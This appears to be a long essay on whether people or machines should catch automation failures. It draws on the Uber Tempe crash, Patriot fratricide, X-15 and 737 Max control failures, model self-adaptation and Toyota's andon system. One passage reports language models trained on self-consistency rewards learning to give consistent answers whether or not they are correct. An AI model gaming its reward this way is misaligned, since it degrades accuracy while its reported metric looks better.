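*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. It found no trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because an experiment can show that trade-off only if automation first improves routine performance, and earlier results that Jamieson and Skraaning reported from licensed nuclear operators had shown no routine benefit from automating more of the procedures.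 Those operators did become more aware of the situation as automation increased, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. It remains unclear whether the effect holds for skilled crews.

### How long a takeover takes

After noticing a failure, a person still has to act. Driving researchers have measured this step more often than anyone else, usually by sounding an alarm in a simulator and timing the driver's first response. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues analyzed 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds, with averages for particular conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and less time if they had already been through one takeover.

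A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to resume control at 100 kilometres an hour has travelled 75 metres, and may still not be driving well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers resume control in their own time, the slowest took about 26 seconds. The short times in other experiments therefore partly reflect urgent alarms that made drivers grab the wheel quickly.

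All these times are measured from an alarm, so they apply only when the car detects the problem. In two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 drivers, people reacted quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or brake lights ahead, but they often failed to react when the automation malfunctioned.

The United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157, gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over in most circumstances. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself. This fallback follows Bainbridge's advice to let the machine shut itself down where it safely can.

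### What a detection rate is worth

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cases and every failure that the monitor misses does harm. The detection rates from Parasuraman's experiment then have these effects:

| Share of failures the monitor catches | Harmful failures that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 33% | 1 in about 1,500 |
| 82% | 1 in about 5,600 |

The better monitor helps as much as making the machine five and a half times more reliable. The worse one helps as much as making it one and a half times more reliable, which an engineer might achieve by adding a second sensor.

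Bainbridge rejected the idea of keeping the monitor alert by letting the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting the machine and might then waste effort checking everything it did. If more frequent failures raised detection from 33 to 82 per cent, the machine could fail about 3.7 times as often before the harm returned to its old level.

Regular spells of manual control have a drawback too, because people make errors of their own. Suppose a person working alone makes 5 errors in 1,000 cases and handles 5 per cent of cases by hand, and that this practice raises their detection of machine failures from 33 to 60 per cent. The machine's uncaught failures drop from 0.67 to 0.38 per 1,000 cases, but the person's own errors add 0.25, bringing the total to 0.63, almost as high as before. Practising in a simulator avoids these added errors.

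The figures in the table also depend on the monitor being equally likely to catch every failure. But the conditions that make the machine fail often make the monitor fail too, as when fog hides a pedestrian from both a camera and a driver. Suppose half of all failures have such a shared cause, and the monitor catches only 10 per cent of those and 82 per cent of the rest. Overall detection drops to 46 per cent, which leaves one harmful failure in about 1,850 cases. If the monitor also acts in time on only four of every five failures noticed, the figure is one in about 1,600, close to the result for the inattentive monitor in the table.

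A staged test can miss this completely, because the people who design it tend to choose faults that an alert person could see.

Alarms help, and Bainbridge thought them essential for rare events, but when failures are rare, most alarms can be false. An alarm might detect 99 per cent of failures and also sound in 1 per cent of normal cases. If 100 of 100,000 cases are failures, it will sound for 99 of them and for 999 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only about one alarm in eleven is then genuine, and an operator who has answered ten false ones has some reason to respond slowly to the next. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working.

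### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Time | Event |
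|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle. |
| Until 1.2 seconds before | The classification changed repeatedly, among vehicle, bicycle and "other". |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognised that a collision was likely and began a one-second delay. |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended. The car began to slow and sounded an alert. |
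| 0.02 seconds before | The operator took the wheel. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked. |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false detections could make the car brake hard for no reason. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but an average driver needs more than two seconds to respond even to an alarm, and the alarm sounded only after the delay.

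The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Herzberg was visible to a person, so the machine and its monitor failed for different reasons.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second person mostly recorded events on a computer, but their presence would also have made it awkward for the operator to watch television. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

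The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the outcome, though the operator had a real chance to prevent the crash.

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and used cameras that could detect a distracted operator in real time. The software now kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and Uber removed the one-second delay. Uber also left on Volvo's own emergency braking, which it had previously switched off during automated driving. Volvo had simulated the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions, so Uber had lost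 a useful automatic safeguard as well as a human one.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries had to shoot down ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through each decision by hand. *The Human Side of Automation*, a 2005 Army Research Laboratory report that shares its title with Norman's work, says the batteries fought in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored them. They engaged the missiles successfully but also made an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly aircraft, which the report attributes to errors in classifying what the radar had detected.

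On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. An American F-16 pilot then fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Tornado's loss shows how one cause can make both a machine and its human monitors fail. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working, so neither the software nor the crew monitoring it received the signal that would most easily have corrected them. The crew had about a minute to decide and thought they were under attack. According to the inquiry, their training had focused too much on recognising threats and too little on spotting false alarms, and they would probably have identified the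 aircraft if they had waited longer.

Enemy missiles were also rare compared with friendly flights, which made the crews' job harder. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in that phase of the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several mistakes.

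The task force found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. This made sense during a heavy missile attack, when a hesitant crew could die, but not when many friendly aircraft were overhead. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. The Army later improved how Patriot classifies targets and reworked its crew training.

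Bainbridge's timetable suggests why neither full automation nor full human control would have suited the batteries. A ballistic missile leaves time only for a mostly automatic response, while an aircraft usually leaves a minute or more for someone to check whose it is. In 2003 the crews had little preparation for using that time well.

The Army Research Laboratory's report traces the general difficulty to the same two losses Bainbridge described, the loss of skill and awareness of the current situation. It warns that a supervisor's job differs from a traditional operator's and needs its own selection, training and equipment, which an order to pay more attention does not provide.

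### Counting the rescues

Supporters of human monitors can object that Tempe and the Patriot shootings are well known because they ended badly. When a crew corrects a machine and lands normally, investigators seldom write a report. The captain with the fuel leak described his flight voluntarily.

Some rescues become public. In October 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pitched the nose down without warning. The dives injured more than 100 people, but the pilots regained control, stopped trusting the automatic systems and landed at the nearest suitable airport. They couldn't prevent the first dive, which was over in seconds, but they had time to manage the rest of the flight, even with warnings still sounding and the possibility that the fault would return.

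Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA, tried to estimate how often people intervene successfully. He started from an industry finding that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. Over ten years and 244 million airline flights, that comes to roughly 49 million flights with a malfunction. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of them, pilots managed about 157,000 flights with malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

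The ratio corrects a bias in the evidence, but it can't be read as 157,000 rescues. Most of those malfunctions were probably minor, and many aircraft would have landed safely if the pilots had done nothing. A fairer count would include only the flights that would have ended in an accident without the pilots' intervention, and nobody can observe those directly. An airline could estimate their number better by replaying recorded malfunctions in a simulator with the pilots' corrections left out.

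Even a generous count would apply mainly to people like airline pilots, who work in pairs, train regularly in simulators and often have several minutes to think. Bainbridge thought people without time pressure could be "impressive problem solvers". The operator in Tempe worked alone, and the car's alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

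## Can a machine handle what its designers did not foresee?

The alert in Tempe came too late partly because Uber's software did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Whether machines can handle gaps like that depends on which of three abilities is meant.

Handling the unforeseen can involve three abilities. The first is correcting a kind of disturbance the designer planned for. A room's heating controller supplies more power on a colder night, even if nobody predicted that night's temperature. The second is adapting when the machine or its surroundings have changed, for example by finding new settings for a heater that has aged and gives less heat for each command. The third is recognising that neither correction nor adaptation will work. If a window is open and the room needs more heat than the heater can supply, the useful response is to stop or call somebody.

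A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. NASA's F-15 controller restored a lost stability margin without any information about the fault, but it could not detect that its own adjustments were using up another part of the margin.

### An error that never goes away

The stability proof for adaptive control assumed that the designer's equation had the right form and that nothing disturbed the aircraft. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happens when neither assumption quite holds, as in every physical system. Designers leave small, fast effects known as unmodelled dynamics out of their equations, such as the lag of a motor or the flexing of a wing. Sensors also pick up offsets and electrical hum.

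The trouble starts with the update rule, which changes the gain kx in proportion to −x·e, where x is the measured roll rate and e is the error. Suppose the aircraft is steady, the pilot requests no roll and the sensor reads 0.1 degrees per second too high. Then x and e are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the rule lowers kx. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, x and e are both −0.1, but their product is still 0.01, so the rule lowers kx again. Hum that swings between the two readings therefore lowers kx almost continuously. The proof relied on the error shrinking to zero, but this error never disappears, so the gain keeps drifting.

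Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine much like the rolling aircraft, with a = −1 and b = 2. Commands reached it through a lag of about an eighth of a second, which the controller's design ignored. In one run they set the target at zero and added a constant 3 to the output, as a faulty sensor might. Their equations give these values as the gain slowly drifts:

| Gain on the measurement | Sensor reading (goal: 0) | True output |
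|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (start) | 1.30 | −1.70 |
| −5 | 0.27 | −2.73 |
| −10 | 0.14 | −2.86 |
| −17 | 0.09 | −2.91 |

At around −17, the lag makes the loop unstable. Until then the measured error shrinks steadily, so anyone judging the controller by it would think it was improving. In the simulation, the output settled for a long time before the instability began. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Halving the part of the disturbance that remains in the output makes the drift take four times as long.

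The lag can also cause instability in a second, faster way. At about 2.6 cycles a second, each correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the swing it should cancel. A strong command at that frequency made the simulated system unstable, while a slightly stronger one at half the frequency did not. Designers can forbid such commands but cannot prevent disturbances. An ordinary linear controller with fixed gains does not have this weakness, because disturbances do not affect its stability.

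Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive methods of the time "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They acknowledged that part of their argument was heuristic, and they checked it with simulations. A journal published the work in 1985 with a commentary by Karl Åström, co-author of *Feedback Systems*. In an accompanying note, an editor wrote that the work had provoked discussion for years.

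Engineers responded with safeguards that the F-15 team later used. A controller can ignore small errors, let its gains fade when nothing sustains them, or keep them within fixed limits. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, still called robustness to unmodelled dynamics a long-standing problem. It offered a solution based on limiting the gains, for linear systems in which sensors can measure every relevant variable.

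All these safeguards require the designer to estimate something in advance. The F-15 team, for example, overestimated how large an error could be without causing harm.

### The X-15 and its gain changer

A fatal crash had already given researchers a reason to worry about adaptive control. NASA's three X-15 rocket planes made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. That aircraft crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal accident to a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

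Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain how the MH-96 worked in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. Its designers wanted the gain as high as possible without making the aircraft oscillate. The controller filtered its own output to pick out movements at about half a cycle per second, where its designers expected the first signs of instability. It then compared the size of these movements with a fixed threshold, raising the gain if they were smaller and lowering it if they were larger.

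The controller worked well for years. It didn't need a schedule of gains for different speeds and altitudes, or accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

On the last flight, an experiment on board caused an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The disturbance disabled the motors for the small jets that steer the aircraft in thin air and affected a navigation computer. The aircraft drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right when it peaked at 266,000 feet. Ground controllers told Adams he was a little high but in good shape. The drift continued until the X-15 was flying sideways and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

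Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. The MH-96 then began to oscillate. The control surfaces had more effect as the aircraft fell into thicker air, so the gain needed to come down, but the oscillation kept it too high. The surfaces were swinging at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, which left little capacity to respond to other commands. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

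Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 from published data and the radio transcript. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain oscillated. The planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which was excessive on the real flight, stayed normal in the simulation, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although Adams did.

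Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a proof of stability. With the same fault, the X-15 completed the flight almost as well as with no fault. They claim that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

That goes further than a simulation can show. The 80 per cent loss is a guess that fits the drift, and the new controller's equations included an unknown loss of effectiveness and the limits of the control surfaces. The designers therefore knew what kind of fault to expect, though the controller was not given its size. They also tuned the controller at ten points along the planned flight path, not across everything the X-15 might do. The result is good evidence that a machine can adapt to a foreseen kind of fault, but little evidence that it can adapt to an unforeseen kind. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight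 Revisited* (2010), by the same researchers, presents a controller that also combines adaptation with gain scheduling and an allowance for the limits of the control surfaces.

The controller was also only part of the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) stresses electrical and instrument failures, and design oversights in the displays, that affected Adams's decisions. The original accident board thought he had probably misread a needle that could show either roll or sideslip. The MH-96 did not start the spin, but its oscillation removed any chance he had of pulling out of the dive.

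### One sensor on the 737 Max

The Boeing 737 Max software that pushed the nose down used ordinary feedback and did not adapt. It acted on a false measurement, like the heater with the stuck thermometer.

Boeing called the software MCAS, for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The Max had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. MCAS was meant to counter this. It used a reading of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

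The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. If MCAS acted on any reading above 12 degrees (a made-up figure), the reading would not fall to that threshold until the true angle was −9 degrees, with the air striking the wing from above. Until then, the software would treat a diving aircraft as one about to stall.

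Each MCAS activation moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then passed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

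Boeing had considered unwanted movements of the tail and assumed that pilots would deal with them within seconds. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings. So pilots in the tests faced an easier problem than the crew of Lion Air flight 610.

People did catch the fault once, the day before, when the same aircraft had the same problem with a different crew and an extra pilot in the cockpit. The pilots switched off the motors that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the motors, in March 2019, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. The motors came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

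The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column. Comparing two sensors can't identify the faulty one, but that isn't necessary here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The fix needed no new scientific idea. The 737 MAX accidents show how much harm a foreseeable fault can do when designers give software great authority over the aircraft and rely on the crew to handle its failures, but they are weaker evidence that some faults are impossible to foresee.

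### Models that adjust themselves in use

Controllers like MCAS and the MH-96 at least had a measured quantity to bring back to normal. A program that looks for tumours has no such measurement, because the right answer isn't available when a scan arrives. Researchers have tried to make learned models adapt without right answers by using the models' confidence in their own predictions.

A common version minimises entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If a model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

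H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

When there are two possible answers, a 60–40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), a 90–10 prediction 0.33, and a certain one zero. As new data come in, the method adjusts some of the model's settings to lower the average entropy of its predictions. The reasoning is that a good model is usually confident, so settings that restore confidence on blurred or unfamiliar images may also restore accuracy.

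Machines often can handle conditions their designers did not foresee. In 2021, Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced Tent, a method that adjusts only the numbers that rescale signals inside a neural network. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, it cut the error rate from about 60 per cent to 44 per cent without using any correct labels.

This method can fail because a model can also lower its entropy by giving every input the same answer. Suppose ten scans arrive from a new scanner. The program gives eight of them a 70 per cent chance of being healthy and the other two a 70 per cent chance of showing a tumour. The method can change only one setting, which shifts all ten predictions in the same direction. Shifting towards "healthy" makes eight predictions more certain and two less certain, so the average entropy falls. As the method keeps shifting, the two tumour predictions cross 50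 per cent and become "healthy" too. Every further shift then makes all ten predictions more certain, until the program is fully confident that every scan is healthy and misses both tumours.

The same collapse happens in real models, which have many settings. In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of images whose corruption kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted, including some built to resist collapse. Resetting the model to its original settings at regular intervals did at least as well as any of them.

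The problem remained in tests in 2025. Jisu Han and colleagues reported that entropy minimisation often made a model assign every image to the same class, and they proposed a more stable variant. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tried a related idea on language models, rewarding a model when its answer to a mathematics problem matched the majority of its attempts. At first, accuracy rose almost as much as it did in training with correct answers. With longer training, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

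As in the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the number the machine was minimising improved while its performance got worse. A small set of cases with known answers would reveal this. A hospital could run 200 old scans with confirmed diagnoses through the program every night and restore the previous day's version if the program did worse. This would catch a program that calls every scan healthy, but it might miss a failure confined to the new scanner if all the old scans came from a different make of scanner.

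### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A more cautious program would leave its settings alone and flag any scan that did not resemble its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Some methods flag an input when the model's confidence is low. Others look at the list of numbers the network uses internally to represent an input, and flag the input when that list is far from those of the training examples.

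Yucen Li and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that both methods have a basic flaw. A model that has learned to tell cats from dogs keeps the features that separate them. If a picture of an aeroplane has some of the features that indicate a cat, the model may confidently call it a cat. Conversely, the model has low confidence when an ordinary picture of a cat looks rather like a dog. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove the flaw.

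Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under some broad conditions, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar ones alone. Detection becomes possible when designers can assume something about how the unfamiliar inputs will differ, so they must still foresee part of the problem.

Detectors can still catch many ordinary mistakes. A hospital that sends a knee scan to a program trained on chests would probably get a warning. But the tumour program's scans with the new contrast dye look normal in most respects, and a detector may miss the one difference that matters.

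### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs 9 points. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − 9 × (1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. If wrong answers cost nothing, guessing is always worthwhile.

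Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that language models guess because most tests count only correct answers, so declining to answer scores no better than an error. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on a test of short factual questions. One declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The other declined 52 per cent and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by correct answers would put the first model slightly ahead, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

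Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee this kind of restraint. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 language models questions that had no answer, left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining such questions, even in mathematics and science, where that training was supposed to help. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the figures may be out of date. The scoring still has its effect, though, and developers can change it.

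A confidence threshold of 0.9 also helps only if a model is right about nine times in ten when its confidence is 90 per cent. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating confidence and found that all of them became less accurate as the data moved further from the training data. The estimates are therefore least reliable in situations the designers did not foresee, where they are needed most.

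### A hundred false alarms for every real one

When 1 case in 1,000 is a failure, an alarm that catches 99 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal cases is right about one time in eleven. If failures occur only once in 10,000 cases, the same detector does far worse. In a million cases it gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 99 | 1 | 100 |
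| Normal cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are genuine. A machine that handled one case a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day and a genuine one about once a week.

To make half the alarms genuine, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. In theory, adding a second detector of the same quality would achieve this if the machine acted only when both raised the alarm. Both would flag 98 of the 100 failures and about 100 of the normal cases. This works only if the detectors make mistakes independently, and two that use the same camera will often be wrong about the same cases.

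Whether so many false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If the machine stops, the detector causes about 101 needless stops for every failure it catches, so it is worth having if a failure does more than about 101 times as much harm as a needless stop. A detector that makes a warehouse robot pause for two seconds easily meets that condition. A detector that calls a person is harder to justify, because the false alarms will probably also slow the response to a real one.

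### Why some surprises may always remain

Woods argues that surprises would continue even if engineers kept improving all these methods. His theory of graceful extensibility assumes that resources are finite, which he says makes systems brittle, and that change never stops. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, observes that both assumptions sound banal but that designers often fail to account for them.

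If a machine, team or company can handle only a limited range of events, and new events keep arriving, one will eventually fall outside that range. The outcome then depends on whether the system can extend its range. Woods calls this ability graceful extensibility and treats it as the opposite of brittleness.

Stretching usually requires help from outside the unit in trouble. When the main burst on Mill Lane, the waterworks coped because the hospital had a reserve tank and the operator could call a fitter. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), another post on the blog, describes operators improvising in this way when a failure is completely new, changing the system until it works again. On this view, the machine and its operators form a single self-correcting system in which the people make the corrections.

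The theory gives no general reason to prefer people to machines, because people have finite resources too. The operator could not have dealt with ten burst mains at once. Woods's assumptions make it likely that some surprises will always remain, but the theory does not predict how often they will occur. The case for paying a human monitor depends on that frequency and on how much damage the surprises do. If a machine met one every few centuries and did little harm each time, its owners could reasonably accept that.

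Woods makes a more practical argument with what he calls Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and prototyping tools are now so good that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. The catch is that a working product must also be robust enough for real conditions, and the demonstration gives little idea of how much more robustness that takes. The modern controller that saved the simulated X-15 is a fair example, since nobody has flown it with a real electrical fault.

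More testing only slowly narrows the gap between the cases designers foresaw and the cases that occur. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 cases, engineers need about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for cases like those they tested. If a town changes its road layout or a hospital changes the dye it uses, some of that evidence no longer applies.

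Doyle's work with Jean Carlson also suggests that systems tuned to withstand expected disturbances can become more fragile to unexpected ones, because each protective part adds ways to fail. Boeing added MCAS, for example, to improve the aircraft's handling in a rare situation, but it created a danger in ordinary flight.

### Somewhere safe to stop

Supporters of self-correcting machines reasonably reply that a machine doesn't need to solve or even identify every problem. It only needs to detect that something is wrong while it can still reach a fallback state, a condition in which it can do little harm. A heater, for example, can switch off whether the cause is a stuck sensor, a chewed cable or something nobody has thought of.

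Having a fallback state makes the task much easier, but the machine must notice trouble and reach that state before harm occurs. A driverless car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 9 seconds and 130 metres to stop with gentle braking. If it takes 2 seconds to notice a problem, it needs 11 seconds in all. That is fast enough to handle a gradual loss of sensor quality in fog, but not a pedestrian 5 seconds ahead whom the software has failed to recognise.

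The fallback state also has to be safe where the machine is. A stationary car is usually safe at the kerb, but not on a railway crossing, and robotaxi companies have had to change their software after cars stopped in bad places. The fallback also must not depend on the part that has failed, because a car with unreliable cameras may be unable to find the kerb.

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop. It can switch to a simpler controller, as the F-15 did when its adaptive software exceeded the limits, but a person or a machine must still fly it to a runway. Switching works only if the simpler controller can manage the aircraft in its present condition. If the damage is so severe that only the adaptive controller can keep the aircraft stable, disengaging it makes things worse. Designers of airliners therefore rely on duplicate sensors and computers, and on reduced modes of control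 that keep the aircraft flying with fewer automatic protections. When these are not enough, they usually rely on the crew.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The flight computers detected that the readings disagreed, and within seconds the autopilot correctly disconnected and sounded an alarm. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but by then the pilots had raised the nose too far. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

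## What factories, fighter aircraft and insulin pumps gained by combining the two

When the autopilot of Flight 447 disconnected, the pilots had to take over all the flying at once. Other systems make the handover between person and machine less demanding. Toyota's looms and assembly lines stop when something goes wrong and leave the repair to a worker. A safety system on the F-16 fighter lets the pilot fly and takes control briefly only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, while the wearer enters meals and deals with faults.

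| Arrangement | Who acts first | What triggers the handover | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota loom or assembly line | The machine or a worker, by signalling or stopping | A broken thread, a failed check or a pulled cord | Defects and working hours, for whole factories |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | The pilot | A predicted escape path that comes too close to the terrain | Pilots and aircraft saved |
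| Hybrid closed-loop insulin pump | The pump, every few minutes | A meal, a lost sensor signal or an alarm | Time with blood glucose in the target range, in randomised trials |

### A loom that stops when a thread breaks

Toyota calls its method jidoka. The word normally means "automation", but Toyota writes it with a character that includes the sign for a person, and English translators often translate it as "automation with a human touch".

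The method goes back to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the Toyota car company. A loom that keeps running after a thread breaks weaves a flaw into the cloth, so weavers used to watch for breaks. On Toyoda's Type G loom of 1924, each lengthwise thread held up a thin strip of metal. When a thread broke, the strip dropped and tripped a mechanism that stopped the loom. The weaver then tied the thread and restarted the loom. Toyota claims in its own histories that one worker could look after dozens of these looms, but it tends to leave out earlier looms that also stopped themselves. British looms had stopped for a missing crosswise thread since the 1840s, and the American Northrop loom of the 1890s stopped for broken lengthwise ones.

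The strip of metal stops the loom without identifying whether poor yarn, dry air or a worn part broke the thread. Stopping is a harmless fallback, so the weaver can take as long as the repair requires. Nobody has to stay alert for a rare event. The loom fails obviously, as Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to do.

### The cord above the assembly line

Car factories have no equivalent of the falling strip for many faults. For example, a worker may feel that a bolt won't tighten properly even though no sensor detects it. Toyota therefore gave workers a cord that lights a signal board when pulled. It is called the andon cord, after the Japanese word for a paper lantern, because of this light. In 2014 the company began replacing the cords in Japan with buttons.

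Pulling the cord does not usually stop the line. According to *The Toyota Way* (2004), by Jeffrey Liker, an engineer at the University of Michigan, the pull turns on a yellow light and the car keeps moving. A team leader comes to help the worker fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, typically in less than a minute. If they succeed, the leader cancels the signal. Otherwise that section of the line stops, but a reserve of seven to ten cars lets the next section keep working for several minutes.

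The delay keeps most cord pulls from stopping the line. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 case study for Harvard Business School reported that each worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls led to a stop. For an illustrative 300 workers, that comes to 3,600 pulls and 300 stops a shift. If each stop halted the whole line for a minute, the plant would lose 300 minutes of a 450-minute shift. But the Georgetown line normally ran about 95 per cent of the time, so most stops must have been very short or confined to one section.

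Stopping the line early can still be worth the lost production. If a line makes a car a minute and an inspector finds a badly fitted part five hours after it was installed, the line has built 300 more cars, and other parts may cover the mistake. A worker who reports the mistake at once limits the damage to one or two cars, and the team can look for the cause while the evidence is still there.

The method is weaker when a repair takes too long. In the Georgetown case, the plant had trouble with seats from a supplier. It let cars with faulty seats continue down the line and fixed them afterwards, because waiting for a replacement would have held up the rest of the line. Cars began to fill the parking area, and the line's running time fell to about 85 per cent.

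### What Toyota's factories can prove

Toyota's admirers often say that when Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who developed its production system, first let workers stop the line, it stopped constantly. In their account, workers then removed the causes one by one until it hardly ever stopped. This may be roughly true, but it is a company story with no published figures. If the Georgetown plant had anything like 300 workers, they were still pulling the cord thousands of times a shift.

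Independent measurements compare whole factories. In the 1980s John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the hours worked at several plants, adjusting for differences in the cars they made. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, sets his results beside the assembly defects that buyers reported.

| Plant | Working hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
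|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham (1986) | 31 | about 130 |
| Toyota, Takaoka (1986) | 16 | 45 |
| NUMMI, Fremont (1987) | 19 | 45 |

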